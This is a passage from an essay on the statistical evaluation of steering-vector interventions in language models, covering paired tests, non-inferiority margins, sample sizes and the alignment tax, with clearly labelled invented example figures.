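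Researchers can also screen a vector before the main experiment. Ong and colleagues kept a set of prompts only if the resulting vector moved its target behavior at least 1.5 times as much as it moved any other behavior.

### Useful control

A claim of useful control should include the joint success rate and a table comparing each task's results with and without steering. The table is needed because averages can hide differences in how steering affects individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes earlier studies in which vectors worked on average but had little effect, or the opposite effect, on some samples.

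The comparison with prompting matters because *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found no steering method that beat prompting on both control and side effects. It should also be made at equal target hit rates. Suppose prompting makes 68% of programs hit the target and steering makes 75% do so, but fewer of the steered programs work. The extra damage might come only from pushing harder. The researcher can lower the steering strength until it also gives about 68% on a set of tuning tasks, then compare the two methods on new tasks. Since

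joint success rate = target hit rate × share of hits that work

any difference in the joint rate at equal hit rates must come from the share of hits that work. If 70% of the steered hits work and 60% of the prompted ones do, the joint rates are 47.6% and 40.8%.

A paper should tune the prompt as much as the steering vector. If no prompt can match steering's hit rate, that is an advantage of steering, and the paper can report it separately, along with how many fewer programs work under steering.

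### Alignment progress

A claim of alignment progress is about how the model will behave in use, so the tests have to resemble that use. Bonás and colleagues' study gets several things right. They used 35 scenarios to build the direction, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength and 40 for the final test. They kept closely related requests and their translations in the same group. They considered only strengths at which accuracy on legitimate tool-use tasks fell by no more than 5 points.

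Bonás and colleagues also tested their vectors in simulated environments that carry out the tool calls. Steering Llama-3.1-8B away from harmful calls cut the share of unsafe runs from 59.5% to 41.5%. But they measured legitimate tool use on different prompts, so we can't tell from the study what share of runs were both safe and successful.

Choosing the steering strength on the test tasks tends to make a method look better than it is, as DuoSteer's results on code injection showed. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* chose one strength per method on its full set of ordinary evaluation prompts before testing other languages. It acknowledges that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

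Reporting only the output at the best strength for each prompt would be even worse, because it would hide how hard it is to find one strength that works for all prompts. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models toward 150 concepts at many strengths. Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of outputs both showed the concept and answered the prompt coherently, and the range of strengths that worked varied widely between concepts.

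### Why "no significant drop" doesn't show preservation

A small test can easily miss a real loss in performance, yet papers often cite a statistically non-significant drop as evidence that an intervention preserved performance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result is consistent both with equal performance and with too little data.

Many of a model's answers can change even when its score stays the same. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied compressed models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. They found many "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, even where accuracy had barely moved. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two had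 exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right.

McNemar's test (1947) uses these changed answers. In an invented example, a team steers a coding model toward secure code and runs one program per task before and after steering, on 700 tasks.

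| Programs (invented figures) | Work after steering | Fail after steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked before steering | 448 | 42 | 490 |
| Failed before steering | 28 | 182 | 210 |
| Total | 476 | 224 | 700 |

The 630 tasks with the same outcome both times don't show whether steering did more harm than good. The other 70 consist of b = 42 broken programs and c = 28 repaired ones. If steering had no net effect, each of these changes would be equally likely to be a breakage or a repair, like 70 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 42 to 28, in either direction, would then be about 0.12, so the drop is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

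Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided version of the test, which tests only for losses. Here it gives a p-value of about 0.06, which still isn't significant. With much more data, the same test can detect small losses. On 25,282 questions, they detected a 0.79-point fall in a compressed model (p = 0.000017).

Some answers change between runs even without steering. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unmodified model at temperature 0, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Up to 2.8% switched when the hardware or serving software changed. A steering claim therefore needs a second unsteered run, even at temperature 0.

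### The paired standard error

McNemar's test tells us whether there is evidence of a difference, but not how large the difference could be. For that we need a confidence interval. The estimated change in the pass rate on n tasks is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

SE = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

Suppose a steered model fails 8 of HumanEval's 164 tasks that the original passed, and passes 8 that the original failed. The pass rate stays the same, so the second term is zero and the standard error is √(16/164/164) = 0.0244, or 2.4 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times this on either side, or about ±4.8 points. The steered model could therefore still be 4 points worse than the original on tasks of this kind, even though their scores were the same.

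Treating the two runs as independent samples would make the interval much wider, about ±9.9 points if the model passes 70% of tasks both times. The paired interval is narrower because it accounts for the fact that the same tasks tend to be easy or hard in both runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing for any comparison on the same questions and calls the improvement "free".

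The formula is meant for independent tasks. If several questions concern the same passage, or several prompts are translations of one request, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

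Sampling several programs per task and averaging their results reduces the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the model's output. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two samples per task cut the variance by a third compared with one, and four cut it by half. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behavior of the model being tested.

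### Testing for preservation

In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the loss is at least as large as a margin m, instead of that there is no loss. The researcher must reject this hypothesis to claim that the loss is smaller than m. To do so, the researcher computes a 90% interval for the change and checks that its lower end lies above −m, which is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 5% level.

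Medical researchers use such tests to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is good enough. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower-dose amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The researchers would accept the lower dose if it was less than 8 percentage points worse. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the lower dose passed.

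In the HumanEval example, the 90% interval is ±4.0 points. The steered model would pass with a 5-point margin but not with a 3-point margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the stricter 95% interval, so a paper should state which interval it used.

The two kinds of test can disagree in either direction:

- In the invented secure-code result, the pass rate fell by 2 points with a standard error of 1.19, so the 90% interval runs from −4.0 to 0.0. The drop is not significant, but the data can't rule out a 3-point loss.
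- *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models. All four were small enough to fall within its 10-point margin.

A steering claim should also report the result for each task, even when the average is within the margin, because an average can hide uneven damage. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a small model on preferred and rejected answers and tested it on three tasks with a margin of 5 points in either direction. On one task, accuracy fell by 0.55 points and the model passed. On another, accuracy fell by 3.52 points and the model failed because the interval extended past 5. On the third, accuracy fell by 30 points.

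### How many tasks a test needs

Before running anything, researchers can estimate how many tasks they will need. If steering causes no true loss and a share p of the tasks change outcome, the number is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / m²

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing (80% power). With p = 0.10 and m = 0.03, n is 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.0009, or about 690 tasks.

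| Share of tasks that change outcome | 2-point margin | 3-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 773 | 344 | 124 |
| 10% | 1,546 | 687 | 248 |
| 20% | 3,092 | 1,374 | 495 |

With only 164 tasks and 10% of outcomes changing, a test meant to rule out a 3-point loss would pass a harmless intervention about one time in three. If steering lowered the score by 1 point, ruling out a 3-point loss would take more than 1,500 tasks, because the test would have to distinguish a 3-point loss from a 1-point loss rather than from no loss.

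Singh uses this formula to plan two-sided equivalence tests, which must rule out a large gain as well as a large loss. The number of items it gives provides only about 60% power for those tests, and reaching 80% would take nearly 40% more items. For the one-sided test here, the formula's number is enough for 80% power.

The number of questions needed depends on how many outcomes the intervention changes, not on how hard the tasks are. In Singh's data, compression typically changed 14.0% of outcomes on MMLU but only 4.8% on GPQA, a harder science test, so MMLU needs almost three times as many questions. These shares may not hold for steering, so a pilot run is a better guide. Steering changed about 7% of outcomes in Tahimic and Cheng's study, judging by counts reconstructed from it.

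*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports a test of nearly this size, with 542 coding tasks and a 3-point margin. After correction for testing several models, a compressed 3-billion-parameter model passed easily, but the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions narrowly failed, both with a p-value of 0.051.

### An invented result, reported in full

Here is how the secure-code team might report its result. Each task has functional tests and attack tests, and before starting, the team set a 3-point margin for lost function. Gains and losses are in percentage points, and intervals are 95% unless marked otherwise.

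| Requirement | Result (invented figures) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Target hit rate | Programs that resist attack: 50% before, 75% after | Pass |
| Random directions | 49% to 54% resist attack | Pass |
| Shuffled labels | At most 58% resist attack | Pass |
| Competing target | Vector for well-documented code: 53% resist attack | Pass |
| Joint success rate | 35% before, 50% after; gain of 11.5 to 18.5 | Pass |
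| Before-and-after table | 42 of 490 working programs broken (8.6%); 28 of 210 failing ones repaired (13.3%) | Reported |
| Function preserved within 3 points | 70% before, 68% after; 90% interval −4.0 to 0.0 | Fail |
| Prompting at equal hit rate (68%) | Joint rate: steering 47%, prompting 46%; difference −1.5 to +3.5 | No worse, not shown to be better |
| Strength fixed on held-out data | Chosen on 200 other tasks | Pass |
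| Shifted prompts: 300 urgent requests | Working programs: 68% before, 59% after; change −13.6 to −4.4 | Fail |
| Realistic tasks: 60 changes to large projects | Joint rate: 20% before, 23% after; change −8 to +15 | Inconclusive |

The causal claim holds. The team can also claim useful control for developers who need secure code, since 105 more of the 700 programs both work and resist attack. But it can't claim that steering preserved function or beats prompting, and it can't yet claim alignment progress. Testing on a larger set of realistic tasks might resolve the inconclusive row, but the team would need a better steering vector or a narrower claim to address the loss on urgent requests.

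The team should also release the result for every task, so that others can check the scoring. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one unmodified model's text, the model's accuracy on a set of math problems went from 23.2% to 56.6%. Singh's audit also covered 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none came with task-by-task results for the tasks it relied on.

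### When safety is worth a loss

Researchers call the performance a model gives up for safety the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = general ability before safety training − general ability after it

One could object that a strict test for lost performance would reject valuable safety methods. If steering stopped a model from helping with a serious attack, a 5-point drop on coding tasks might be acceptable.

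The standard allows this trade, but researchers should state what was lost. A team can set a wide margin and defend it, or give up the claim of preservation and report the loss beside the gain. As with unlearning, it can also list the intended losses before training. The invented team's loss is 2 points if every working program counts as usable, but there is no loss if programs must also be secure, because the joint rate of working, secure programs rose by 15 points.

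Making a model safer does not always make it less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as an inevitable loss of ability and cites several studies that found one. But *QA-LIGN* (2025) reports gains in safety and a 4.09% improvement in grade-school math. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that one must fall as the other rises.

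An intervention may also do damage in areas nobody has checked. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) raised refusals on one set of harmful requests from 38.1% to 91.5%, while accuracy on math and medical questions fell by only 0.4 points each. But it reports only that refusals of harmless requests stayed below 27%, and neither accuracy score measures those refusals.

Developers have a practical reason to care how much ability a model loses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that they are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is easy to implement and reduces ability only a little.

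### Targets without tests, and the cost of testing

Only a judge can score a target such as kindness, but the task can still have its own executable test. If neither the target nor the task has one, paired statistics still apply. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* first compares two samples from the same model to see how much difference its method reports when nothing has changed, and it fixes its equivalence bounds in advance. For scores that aren't simply right or wrong, Kübler and colleagues replace McNemar's test with a permutation test, which estimates how large a difference chance alone would produce.

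Early research may not have the resources for all this, but it can stop at a causal claim, which doesn't require running any programs. Showing useful control takes more work, but 700 tasks run under seven conditions (unsteered twice, steered, prompted and three controls) come to 4,900 programs, while Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered outputs for their study. The analysis takes little effort because *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free library that computes paired tests and intervals from a table of results.

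Researchers can also shorten the search for a good steering strength. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the first few tokens whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. Using it, they found nearly optimal strengths with a small fraction of the usual computation. The classifier predicts how a judge would rate the text, so researchers still have to run the final programs to check that they work.

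Shrinking the test set is riskier. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Dropping these nearly halved the test and kept about 86% to 89% of the changes caused by two kinds of compression. But strong steering can break tasks that the model always solved before, and developers most need to know about those failures. Dropping only the tasks the model never solves is safer, because steering can't break them. The dropped tasks should still count in the total, or the same number of broken programs would look like a larger percentage loss.

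### Capability is not alignment

A steering vector could raise the joint rate entirely by repairing broken programs, which would make the model more capable but not necessarily safer. The invented team can check this by looking only at the 448 programs that worked both before and after steering. If 225 of them resisted attack before steering and 330 did afterward, the gain came from better security rather than repairs.

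Preserved ability doesn't prove safety either. *STR* (2026) describes experiments by Goyal and Daumé in which steering kept general abilities and ordinary refusals intact but left the model less robust to adversarial prompts. The shifted prompts used to test an alignment claim should therefore include deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguard. Functional tests also can't show that the model's aims or judgment have improved.

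### Who chooses the margin

A researcher who has already seen a 4-point loss can claim that a 5-point loss was always acceptable. Even careful researchers can let the results set the margin. Singh planned to judge published claims against a 2-point margin, or against a claim's own margin if it stated one. No claim stated one, but Singh at first treated the losses measured in the papers as their margins. This raised the number of claims counted as resting on too few test items from 1 of 12 to 5 of 12, and Singh later withdrew the interpretation.

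The basic protection is to publish the margin and the reason for it before anyone sees the results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement or the known noise in the measurement. For a coding model, that could be the number of extra failures a team's reviewers can handle in a week. Yuan set the 5-point margin in advance but acknowledges that it was a judgment call.

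Koobs and Koning (2026) argue in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that a fixed margin is often impossible to justify. They propose reporting the smallest margin the data support at a confidence level chosen beforehand. In the HumanEval example, that margin would be a loss of about 4.0 points, and readers could decide whether that is acceptable. Trying several confidence levels and picking the most convenient one would invalidate the statistical guarantee, unless researchers use a method designed for it. Koobs and Koning also provide such a method. Regulators of clinical trials still expect a fixed margin.

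Such a bound is weaker than a claim of preservation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls its bounds "exclusion bounds" because it derived them from the data, and it treats wide ones as inconclusive. The two approaches also work well together. *CoVeR* (2026) fixed a 2-point margin before its main run and also reported results at 1 and 1.5 points. A steering paper that did the same would let readers apply a stricter margin.
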